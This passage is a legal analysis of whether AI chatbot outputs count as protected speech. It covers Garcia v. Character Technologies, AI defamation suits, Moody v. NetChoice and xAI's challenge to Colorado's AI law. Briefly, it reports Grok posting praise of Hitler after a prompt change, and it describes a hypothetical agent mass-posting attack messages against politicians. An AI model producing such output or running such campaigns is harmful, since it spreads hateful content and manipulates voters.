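Conway signed the order on May 20, 2025. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the other claims against the company and Google proceed. Three parts of the order concern free speech.

Conway first held that the company could assert its users' rights. Parties normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men it stopped her from serving. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. This ruling decided only who could make the argument. She called the users' right "purported" and wrote that the defendants still had to show that the outputs were protected speech. An Associated Press story on the Free Speech Center's site went further than the order, reporting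 that she had found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech".

Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the bots to video game characters and to people on social media, and courts have protected both games and social media. Conway said they had not explained how the bots resembled those things in the ways that matter. Courts protect games because games communicate ideas, and she asked whether a large language model's output is expressive in the same sense. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that tool than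 that of an algorithm carrying out a person's decision.

Finally, she held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, and not the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could be hard to apply, because Garcia also complained about the design choice to give the bots human mannerisms, and some of those, such as "Uhm" and "Heh", are words in the output.

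Conway did not hold that chatbot outputs fall outside the First Amendment. She also did not say which test would apply if they are speech, or whether the defendants were liable for Sewell's death. The civil liberties group FIRE called her free speech analysis "cursory" in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student journal article, makes a better objection, which is that *Garcia* gave the speaker "undeserved priority". Conway allowed the company to argue from its users' right to read, but then tested that argument by asking whether a human had made an expressive choice in producing the text, which is mainly a question about speakers.

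Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway refused to certify the appeal that July, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Conway's earlier order remains a trial judge's preliminary view, and other courts are free to disagree.

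### Rulings in defamation cases

Courts have come closest to the same question in defamation suits. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* the day before Conway signed her order. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, the fault standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that a court applying that standard has in effect treated the output as capable of defaming someone. But the Georgia court did not address whether the output was protected speech.

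In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over outputs from its Bard chatbot that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the new issues for later. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. If he could prove that, the outputs would look much more like Google's own speech, though defamation law could still apply to them. Garcia had the opposite incentive, because her case was easier if the chatbot's outputs were not anyone's speech.

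OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense in a lawsuit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She has asked a federal court in Florida to reject that defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whether outputs mean anything

The argument for protecting outputs has three premises: outputs are words and images that carry meaning, someone with constitutional rights has a claim to them, and nothing about them removes the protection.

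The first premise seems obvious to many people. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's output is "undeniably expressive". The Supreme Court has not required expression to have a clear message to be protected. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), it said the First Amendment unquestionably protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Arnold Schoenberg's music.

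Unlike Pollock and Schoenberg, a chatbot is not a person. Salib (2024), in the law review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that no one with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. The law professor Dan Burk compares outputs to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, in which people find meaning that no one put there. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, agree with Burk that a model has no self to express, but they reject the comparison to clouds because companies design models to generate content that people understand and refine them to favor some kinds of content over others.

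The reply to Burk shows that outputs have meaning by design, and a court could probably accept the first premise on that basis. But it does not show that any particular sentence is a message from somebody.

### The developer's claim

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets procedures to produce reliable news, and a developer chooses training data and fine-tunes a model to produce reliable answers. The First Amendment protects the publisher's speech, and they see no reason to treat the developer differently because it works through algorithms. A developer can also claim editorial judgment in these choices, as social media companies did in *Moody*.

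They then raise two doubts about their own argument. One is that it may prove too much, since a corporation's hiring decisions also influence what it says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect every hiring decision. The other is that models produce things their developers never intended or imagined.

Salib develops the second doubt. A general-purpose chatbot can write a persuasive case for a tax cut for one user and an equally persuasive case against it for the next, which makes it hard to see either text as the company's opinion. Two other critics, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, argue that speech requires "speech certainty", meaning speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. A developer fails that test whenever a model answers a question, because no one at the company has read the answer.

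The certainty test seems too strict, since a radio station that broadcasts callers live does not know what they will say. It may be better to ask how closely an output follows from a choice the developer made. Volokh and colleagues give the example of people who carefully craft a model to reflect their own views, and its output may well convey those views. Most of what a general chatbot produces about spreadsheets or dinner recipes is much less connected to anyone's views. Volokh and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would require courts to examine the facts of each case closely. They call the developer's claim hard, but think courts may not have to resolve it because users have rights of their own.

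### The user's claim as a speaker

People use chatbots to draft letters, articles and speeches. Volokh and colleagues argue that a model used this way is like a camera. Several federal appeals courts have held that people have a right to record the police in public. A recording is material for the speech of the person who made it, even though it is not the camera's speech. That person chose what to film, just as a chatbot user chooses what to ask.

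Salib denies that an output is the user's speech, but outputs resemble it more in some uses than in others. Someone who asks for a speech opposing a new highway, edits the draft and reads it at a town meeting is plainly speaking. But someone who asks a chatbot what causes migraines did not know the answer beforehand and is not the one saying it, so that person can only claim a right to read it.

### The listener's claim

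Volokh and colleagues think the strongest argument for protecting a chatbot's answers is that users have a right to receive them. This argument rests on cases in which the Supreme Court protected people who wanted to receive speech.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law directed the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that it judged to be communist political propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court struck the law down based on the addressee's rights, so it did not need to decide whether a foreign government sending propaganda had any. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court reversed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found in his house, and wrote that the Constitution protects "the right to receive information and ideas".

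Toni Massaro and Helen Norton applied this reasoning to AI in 2016 and developed it with Margot Kaminski in 2017. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) summarizes their position as based on the value of speech to listeners and the desire to limit government suppression of speech. On both grounds, who is speaking matters much less than what the government is trying to keep from people. If a state banned chatbot answers about abortion, a reader would lose the same arguments whether a professor or a model had written them.

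Critics reply that a right to hear speech presupposes speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a tree falling in a forest, which is not a speaker even if someone hears the crash. Critics can also cite *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which the Supreme Court recognized consumers' right to receive drug price advertising and wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

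Volokh and colleagues point out that readers have a protected interest in Aristotle and Machiavelli, although courts have said that the dead have no constitutional rights. They argue that the right depends on a communication's value to its recipient. But Aristotle and the officials who wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* meant what they wrote. These examples show that a sender need not have constitutional rights, while the dispute is over whether there must be a sender at all. A court would have to extend the cases to cover chatbots.

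There are good reasons to extend free speech protections to chatbots' answers. Chatbots give people arguments and information about politics more than any earlier machine did, and a state could do much damage by controlling those answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, explaining its position in *Garcia*, warned that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration.

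### Whether anything takes the protection away

Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's outputs probably does not depend on whether companies sell them for profit or how new the technology is. Publishers also sell books for profit, and the Court has protected film, cable television and the internet. Volokh and colleagues would apply the weaker protection for commercial speech only to outputs connected to advertising. Volokh notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that the ordinary exceptions, such as defamation, would still apply.

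Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, proposed a different limit in *Machine Speech* (2013). He argued that courts have long withheld full protection from communication that mainly performs a function, even when it uses words or symbols. He distinguished speech products, such as books and blog posts, from communication tools, such as telephones, which carry or process information for someone else. He was writing mainly about search engines and similar software. A chatbot can be either, sometimes within the same conversation, so his distinction probably works better for individual outputs than for whole models.

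An essay in Lawfare observes that treating outputs as speech may subject laws on them to heightened review. A rule against outputs that explain how to make a nerve agent would be content-based, so it could face strict scrutiny. This is a reason to choose the legal test carefully, but it does not settle whether the outputs are speech. Courts faced a similar problem with software, and they accepted that it is speech while still allowing the government to regulate what it does.

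### Software and data as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but federal export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel struck down the licensing rules. It held 2–1 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expressive when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) was brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption code for his students. The Sixth Circuit similarly held that the First Amendment protects source code, but also that courts should take account of what the code can do.

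The Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) on that second point. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the order against posting the program targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to a reader. The court upheld the order.

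*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the case about doctors' prescription records, may help developers more. A lower court in an earlier case had compared such data to beef jerky, a commodity. The Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech, and said there was "a strong argument" that the records were speech too. It did not have to decide that question, because Vermont's law failed even if the records were only a commodity.

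A person wrote the code in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley*, and salespeople in *Sorrell* used the data to prepare what they would say to doctors. None of these courts considered a text with no human author. The cases are more useful for showing how protection varies with what a text does, as three outputs illustrate.

**An essay on a politician.** Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an essay criticizing a senator and posts it online. The essay has meaning, the user adopts it as her own speech, and her readers have an interest in receiving it. The developer has the weakest claim of the three, since the same model would probably also write a defense of the senator. A state that banned AI-written criticism of politicians would still very likely lose in court. Even if Salib is right about the output, a ban on posting the essay restricts the person who posts it.

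If a user asks a chatbot for a program that sorts photographs and reads the code to learn from it, *Junger* supports protecting the code as speech. If the program breaks into other people's computers, *Corley* suggests that a state could restrict it because of what it does. A user who runs a program without looking at the code is not exchanging ideas with anyone, so his claim is weaker than Bernstein's.

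An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, might send a command to a bank's server to transfer money. Nobody reads the command, so there is no listener whose right a state could violate. The closest precedent is probably *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), about software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The Second Circuit held that signals used so mechanically were not protected speech, even though they consisted of words and a person carried them out.

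The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical inventor who tells an agent only to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The agent writes thousands of attack messages, decides whom to target and posts them. The inventor has expressed little beyond the goal, but voters read the messages. If a state banned such campaigns, the outcome of a First Amendment challenge could depend almost entirely on whether courts recognize listeners' right to receive messages that have no human author.

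### If only listeners hold the right

If courts protect outputs only for the sake of the people who read them, a developer could still challenge a ban on outputs, because *Garcia* and *Craig* would let it rely on its users' rights. Its position would be weaker in other ways.

The Supreme Court has sometimes refused to let a supplier rely on a listener's right. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), two years after *Stanley*, it held that a person's right to possess obscene material at home did not protect a man who mailed it to willing adults. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the case matters less for outputs that are not obscene. Listeners have also lost when the government had broad power over the speaker. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit to the United States. The Court acknowledged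 their interest but deferred to the government's control of immigration.

A company and its users may also want different things. In April 2026 a California judge ordered that an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stay blocked after his former girlfriend sued OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so it had little reason to argue for his access. If users hold the right, he could object for himself, though a threat to someone's safety would give the state a strong argument for the block. The conflict was sharper in *Garcia*, where the company invoked its users' rights in a case about the death of one of them, Sewell, whose mother was suing on behalf of his estate.

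Labels would be easier for a state to defend. Volokh and colleagues note that giving listeners more information may fit well with a protection that exists for their benefit. A viewer benefits from learning that a video is AI-made, whereas a developer with its own speech right could object to being made to say so. States could use the same reasoning to defend notices on companion chatbots. An order that a model promote the state's opinions would be harder to defend, because users could object that the government was distorting what they read.

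None of this would remove the developer's free speech rights in what its own employees write, including its training-data summary and safety framework. So xAI's claim against AB 2013 does not depend on who, if anyone, is speaking when Grok answers a question.

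## Whether a developer is like a publisher: Moody v. NetChoice

A developer would be in a stronger position if it had a free speech right of its own in its model's outputs and did not have to rely on its users' rights. The usual argument for such a right compares the developer to a publisher:

- The First Amendment protects a publisher's choice of what to publish.
- A developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides what its model should and should not output.
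- The First Amendment therefore protects the developer's choice.

The Supreme Court has accepted the first step for newspapers, parades and, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), some social media feeds. The second step is harder to defend because a publisher normally knows what it is printing.

### When the Court protects a selection

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. A state law entitled him to a free printed reply, but the *Herald* refused to run one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down the law. It took seriously the complaint that a few media companies had gained great power over public opinion, but held that a state may not replace an editor's choice of material with its own.

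In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court extended this protection beyond the press. Massachusetts courts had ordered the private organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans marching under its own banner. The organizers let in almost everyone else, and their parade had no single theme. The Court ruled unanimously for the organizers, holding that a speaker who combines many voices does not need a narrow message to be protected. That helps a developer, since a general chatbot has no single theme either.

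The Court has rejected similar claims when the company or school was not expressing anything by choosing whom to let in. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), it let California require a mall to admit people handing out leaflets. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because schools "are not speaking when they host interviews".

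A law can also survive even though it interferes with a protected choice about which speech to carry. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a federal rule requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. The Court agreed in 1994 that choosing channels is expressive, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep local stations in business, not to change the mix of views on cable. The Court upheld the rule in 1997.

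### What Moody decided

Texas and Florida passed their laws in 2021. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavoring posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law covered platforms with over 100 million monthly users or $100 million in annual revenue. Among other things, it barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Both laws also required platforms to tell users why they had removed a post. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law on hold, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech."

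All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to send the cases back, because neither appeals court had analyzed the facial challenges properly. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of five, also explained why the Fifth Circuit was wrong about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Both companies publish rules describing content they disfavor, such as hate speech and false claims about vaccines, and use algorithms to apply those rules. Kagan compared the resulting feed to a newspaper's opinion page, since other people write the individual posts but the compilation is the platform's.

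Texas argued that the platforms carry nearly everything and that nobody mistakes a user's post for Facebook's opinion. Kagan replied that the parade organizers in *Hurley* had also let in nearly everyone, and that the Court had never made protection depend on the risk of such a mistake. She also rejected the state's reason for passing the law, to correct a perceived bias against conservatives. A state may not alter private speech to achieve the balance of views it prefers, and that interest fails even intermediate scrutiny.

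Kagan limited these conclusions to "the current record", and Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, considered them nonbinding. In a footnote, Kagan also said the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards.

In her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished algorithms by how closely they follow a human choice. If people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she would protect the removals even if no person reviews them. She thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like, or for an AI tool that judges posts by itself. Judge Conway relied on the AI tool example in *Garcia*. Alito raised a similar doubt, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether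 First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* counts four justices who raised such doubts. Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, which could matter to a Chinese developer.

### Feeds that follow the user

Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that *Moody* protects only a narrow class of curation, consisting of choices that enforce a platform's content guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, 2024). The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* raised the question of what happens when one algorithm both enforces guidelines and follows users' preferences.

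California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, meaning feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the viewer. It does not restrict content moderation, and minors can still search for particular videos. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, and the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed rules in September 2025, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). The court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' "revealed preferences", and held that each platform had to prove where its feed falls.

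Google, Meta and TikTok then brought as-applied challenges with evidence about their systems. Judge Edward Davila ruled against them on August 5 in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He found two separable stages in each system. The companies first remove or demote posts that break their rules, then use data about the user to rank the rest, and SB 976 restricts only the ranking. Meta's ranking system, for example, estimates how likely a person is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into one score.

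The companies said the ranking conveys a message, roughly that "we think you will find this interesting". Davila called the feed a mirror that shows users their own perceived interests. Users can't learn what Meta's executives think of cats from a feed full of cat videos, for example. He also adopted California's comparison to a sentence with a blank in it. The companies decide to show users "whatever fills in that blank", but an algorithm fills it in, whereas people fill it in when the companies ban nudity.

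He also held that human involvement is not enough to make a feed expressive. Employees had set the algorithms to maximize engagement, but he did not consider that goal a message. He also did not accept that a little moderation makes an entire feed expressive. The companies' argument based on users' right to receive information failed too, partly because minors could still search.

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, called the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with part of *Moody*, where Kagan noted that Facebook and YouTube select and rank posts mostly by users' interests and past activity, yet still described the finished feed as the platform's own expression. Davila drew some of his reasoning, including a comparison of feeds to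 "dumb pipes", from Alito's concurrence, which lacked a majority. The companies appealed, and later in August Davila refused to block the law during the appeal because they had not shown irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

A state court reached a similar result in Illinois's suit against TikTok. Illinois alleged that TikTok's algorithm serves only to maximize engagement, regardless of what the videos are about. The suit survived TikTok's First Amendment motion to dismiss, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest.

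### Whether a developer knows what it publishes

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who require "speech certainty", would go further than Davila and deny protection even to content moderation that a company does with machine learning. *Speech Certainty* (2025) bases this requirement on founding-era dictionaries, the reasons for punishing speech, and the editorial judgment cases. Defamation law, for example, aims to deter people from spreading falsehoods, but it could not deter a man who had no way of knowing what his own flyers said. In one of the editorial judgment cases, the *Herald*'s editors knew that the next day's paper would not contain Tornillo's reply.

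Austin and Levy illustrate the argument with two imaginary websites that publish only photos of plums. One programmer writes a rule to publish any photo that is at least 70 percent purple. The other trains a model to recognize plums, and it is right 88 percent of the time, more often than the purple rule. Austin and Levy would protect only the first site's selection, because even its mistakes follow from a rule its programmer wrote, while the second programmer did not write her model's rules and cannot fully explain them. The same reasoning would exclude chatbots from protection, because developers also train them by gradient descent, a process that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.

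Austin and Levy require only that a person who compiles others' speech know which items are in the compilation. This answers the objection that a bookseller does not know every sentence in the shop. A radio station with live callers could similarly argue that it meets the requirement because it knows which callers it put on the air. But a developer has no list of its model's answers, because they do not exist until users ask for them.

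Their test is still odd in that a company can lose protection by adopting a more accurate tool. It also fits poorly with *Moody*, where five justices treated Facebook's and YouTube's feeds as expressive even though algorithms enforce the companies' rules imperfectly. Austin and Levy reply that the Court had little evidence about how those algorithms work. Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam argue instead that algorithms that craft content fall within the First Amendment's coverage, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*.

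A developer can show that it makes choices about content without predicting every sentence its model will write. Its best evidence is probably its written standards. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" for its own. Like Facebook's rules, these documents contain judgments that people made in advance and that apply to every user. Austin and Levy's article suggests a reply based on *FAIR*, where the Court held that conduct does not become expressive because separate speech explains it. In their example, a page praising plums would not turn the model's selection of photos into speech.

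That reply is weaker for refusals, because a chatbot that refuses a request usually tells the user in words that it will not help. By contrast, someone who saw a military recruiter interviewing off campus could not tell whether the law school objected to the military or had run out of rooms. If a state ordered developers to fulfill requests for racist propaganda that their models now refuse, the case would look much like *Moody*.

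Most state AI laws restrict outputs or require disclosures rather than force developers to produce material they object to. A developer may have editorial reasons to allow an output that a state bans. But if its published rules already forbid that output, it will struggle to show that the ban overrides its editorial judgment.

System prompts are more ambiguous evidence. The developer's employees write them but can't always predict their effects. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it blunter, the chatbot posted messages praising Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized and removed the instructions. The episode shows that a few sentences from a developer can change the viewpoint of a model's outputs in ways the developer may not intend.

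Fine-tuning could fit either side of Davila's distinction. If a developer pays people to rate answers against its written standards, it trains its own judgments into the model. If it trains on whichever answers users like best, the model is closer to a feed that predicts what people will enjoy. The same model may reflect both kinds of training, so a court would need evidence about the training behind the particular behavior that a law affects.

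This evidence better supports protecting particular choices about content than protecting everything a model outputs. xAI argues more broadly in its Colorado suit that designing Grok is itself expression.

### Five comparisons

Lawyers and scholars compare developers to several other businesses, and each comparison would bring different rules.

| If a developer is like | State control of outputs | Responsibility for a harmful output |
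|---|---|---|
| A newspaper | The state could not dictate lawful content to change the mix of views | The developer answers for outputs as its own words, under the usual fault rules |
| A bookseller | The state could not punish the developer for unlawful outputs it had no way of knowing about | The developer is liable only with some degree of knowledge |
| A search engine | The state could not dictate which lawful results to show | The developer has little liability for other people's pages, but may answer for text its model writes |
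| The maker of an author's tool | A ban on outputs would restrict the user's speech | The user is mainly responsible |
| The maker of a product | The state could set safety rules that do not target ideas | The developer is liable for defective design or failure to warn |

The bookseller's rule comes from *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, even if the owner did not know what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer could argue that strict liability for every output would similarly make it block many harmless ones. But someone injured by a book can sue its author, whereas the developer and the user may be the only parties involved in producing a chatbot's answer.

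Developers can cite *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which New York activists sued the Chinese company Baidu for leaving writing about democracy out of its search results. A federal judge dismissed the case because selecting results was editorial judgment. The comparison between chatbots and search engines is strongest when a chatbot finds and links to web pages, and weaker when it writes its own answer.

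A model would still have some First Amendment protection if it were treated as an author's tool. In 1983, for example, the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. But the user would then be the main speaker, and a state has more room to regulate some tools than the messages people send with them. Salib puts model outputs in categories that get less protection than ordinary speech, and mentions loudspeakers as an example.

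The product comparison has recently gained support. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that harmed a young user and awarded $6 million. In June 2026 a judge refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). But product law is harder to apply when the harm comes from the information itself. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

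Courts can use different comparisons for different uses of a model. The comparison to a newspaper fits a developer's written standards and refusals fairly well, while the comparison to a product fits features such as age checks. A law that covers many uses, such as a broad ban on certain outputs, is harder to judge by any single comparison.

### Claiming outputs and disclaiming them

A company may want a publisher's free speech rights without legal responsibility for what it publishes. Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. In *Moody*, their trade association argued that the feeds made from those posts are the platforms' own expression.

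The Third Circuit turned that argument against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old, died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" shown in a video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The court relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's suit. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's commentary, observes that Davila's order casts doubt on whether platforms can trade some immunity for more First Amendment protection. Under the two rulings, a company could lose immunity for a video recommendation without gaining a free speech right in it.

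Developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than platforms do, because their models generate the text. They rely more on disclaimers. OpenAI's terms of use have warned that outputs may be wrong or offensive and do not represent the company's views. The terms have also given users ownership of the outputs. A Georgia judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors when ruling for OpenAI in Mark Walters's defamation case.

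A disclaimer does not defeat a claim to editorial judgment. A newspaper can print an opinion piece it disagrees with, and Kagan held that platforms need not endorse the posts they carry. But a disclaimer does make it harder for a developer to argue that a particular answer was its own message. A publisher also cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that someone else supplied the words. *The New York Times* had to defend the advertisement in *Sullivan* even though its staff had not written it.

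## Laws that steer what a model says: xAI v. Weiser in Colorado

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block a state law against discrimination by AI. It argued that the law would force it to rebuild Grok around the state's opinions on race and fairness. Five weeks later Colorado enacted a replacement law, and no court has decided the free speech claim. The claim still matters because courts have not settled how a discrimination law applies to a language model that can discuss politics with one user and help another decide whom to hire.

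### What SB 24-205 required

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 but expressed reservations, and the legislature later postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. Such decisions affect whether, and on what terms, people get jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and the like. Under the broad definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system could be a substantial factor if it generated any content about a person that someone then used as a basis for the decision.

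A developer of a high-risk system had to

- use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" arising from the system's intended and contracted uses,
- give the businesses using the system, called deployers, documents about its training data, its limitations and the steps taken against discrimination,
- post a statement on its website about how it managed those risks, and
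- alert the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that the system had probably caused discrimination.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. A developer that met the documentation rules was presumed to have used reasonable care.

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" extends the definition to unintended bias. For example, a résumé filter that marks down employment gaps might reject more women than men.

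The definition had an exception for systems used for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Much of xAI's case depended on this exception.

### xAI's argument

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins from the idea that developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model. One of its examples is about basketball. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could fine-tune a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, and not Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best player. The complaint also quotes Grok's system prompt, which tells the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

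xAI argued that the duty of care would compel it to change those judgments. It cited methods that researchers have proposed for reducing bias, such as adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer". It could also have to rewrite Grok's prompts or add filters. In xAI's view, Grok's outputs would then express Colorado's opinions about fairness.

The complaint relies on two Supreme Court decisions about compelled speech. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), a Jehovah's Witness had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire license plate. The Court held that the state could not make him display a message he rejected. *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is closer to xAI's case because it also involved a Colorado discrimination law. Lorie Smith wanted to design wedding websites but did not want to create any for same-sex weddings, and the Court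 ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not require her to.

Smith had advantages in *303 Creative* that xAI lacks. Colorado had agreed that her websites were expressive and that she would design other things for gay clients. She would also have written and designed each site herself, whereas nobody at xAI writes Grok's answers. To use the case, xAI would first have to establish that training a model is expression, which depends on the disputed comparison between a developer and a publisher.

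xAI's next argument was that the diversity exception discriminated by viewpoint. It cited *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, in which the city had prosecuted a teenager for burning a cross in a Black family's yard. The Court objected that the city's selective ban on fighting words left people free to use equally abusive words on other subjects, or against bigots. Colorado similarly, according to xAI, condemned only the disparities it disliked.

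xAI also invoked its users' right to receive information, predicting that they would get "sanitized" outputs in place of candid ones. It challenged the required disclosures separately, on the ground that a developer cannot describe its risk of discrimination without adopting the state's contested definition of the word. Its remaining claims were that the law was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado in violation of the Commerce Clause, and denied equal protection by favoring some kinds of discrimination over others.

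### Colorado's best answer

Colorado never filed a response to the complaint, so its defense has to be inferred from the statute and earlier cases. The state's best argument is that SB 24-205 regulated conduct (unfair decisions about jobs, loans and homes) and affected speech only incidentally.

Discrimination laws have always covered some speech. The Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still regulate conduct rather than speech. Even in *R.A.V.*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a law against conduct may incidentally cover some speech, and he gave the federal ban on sex discrimination at work as one example.

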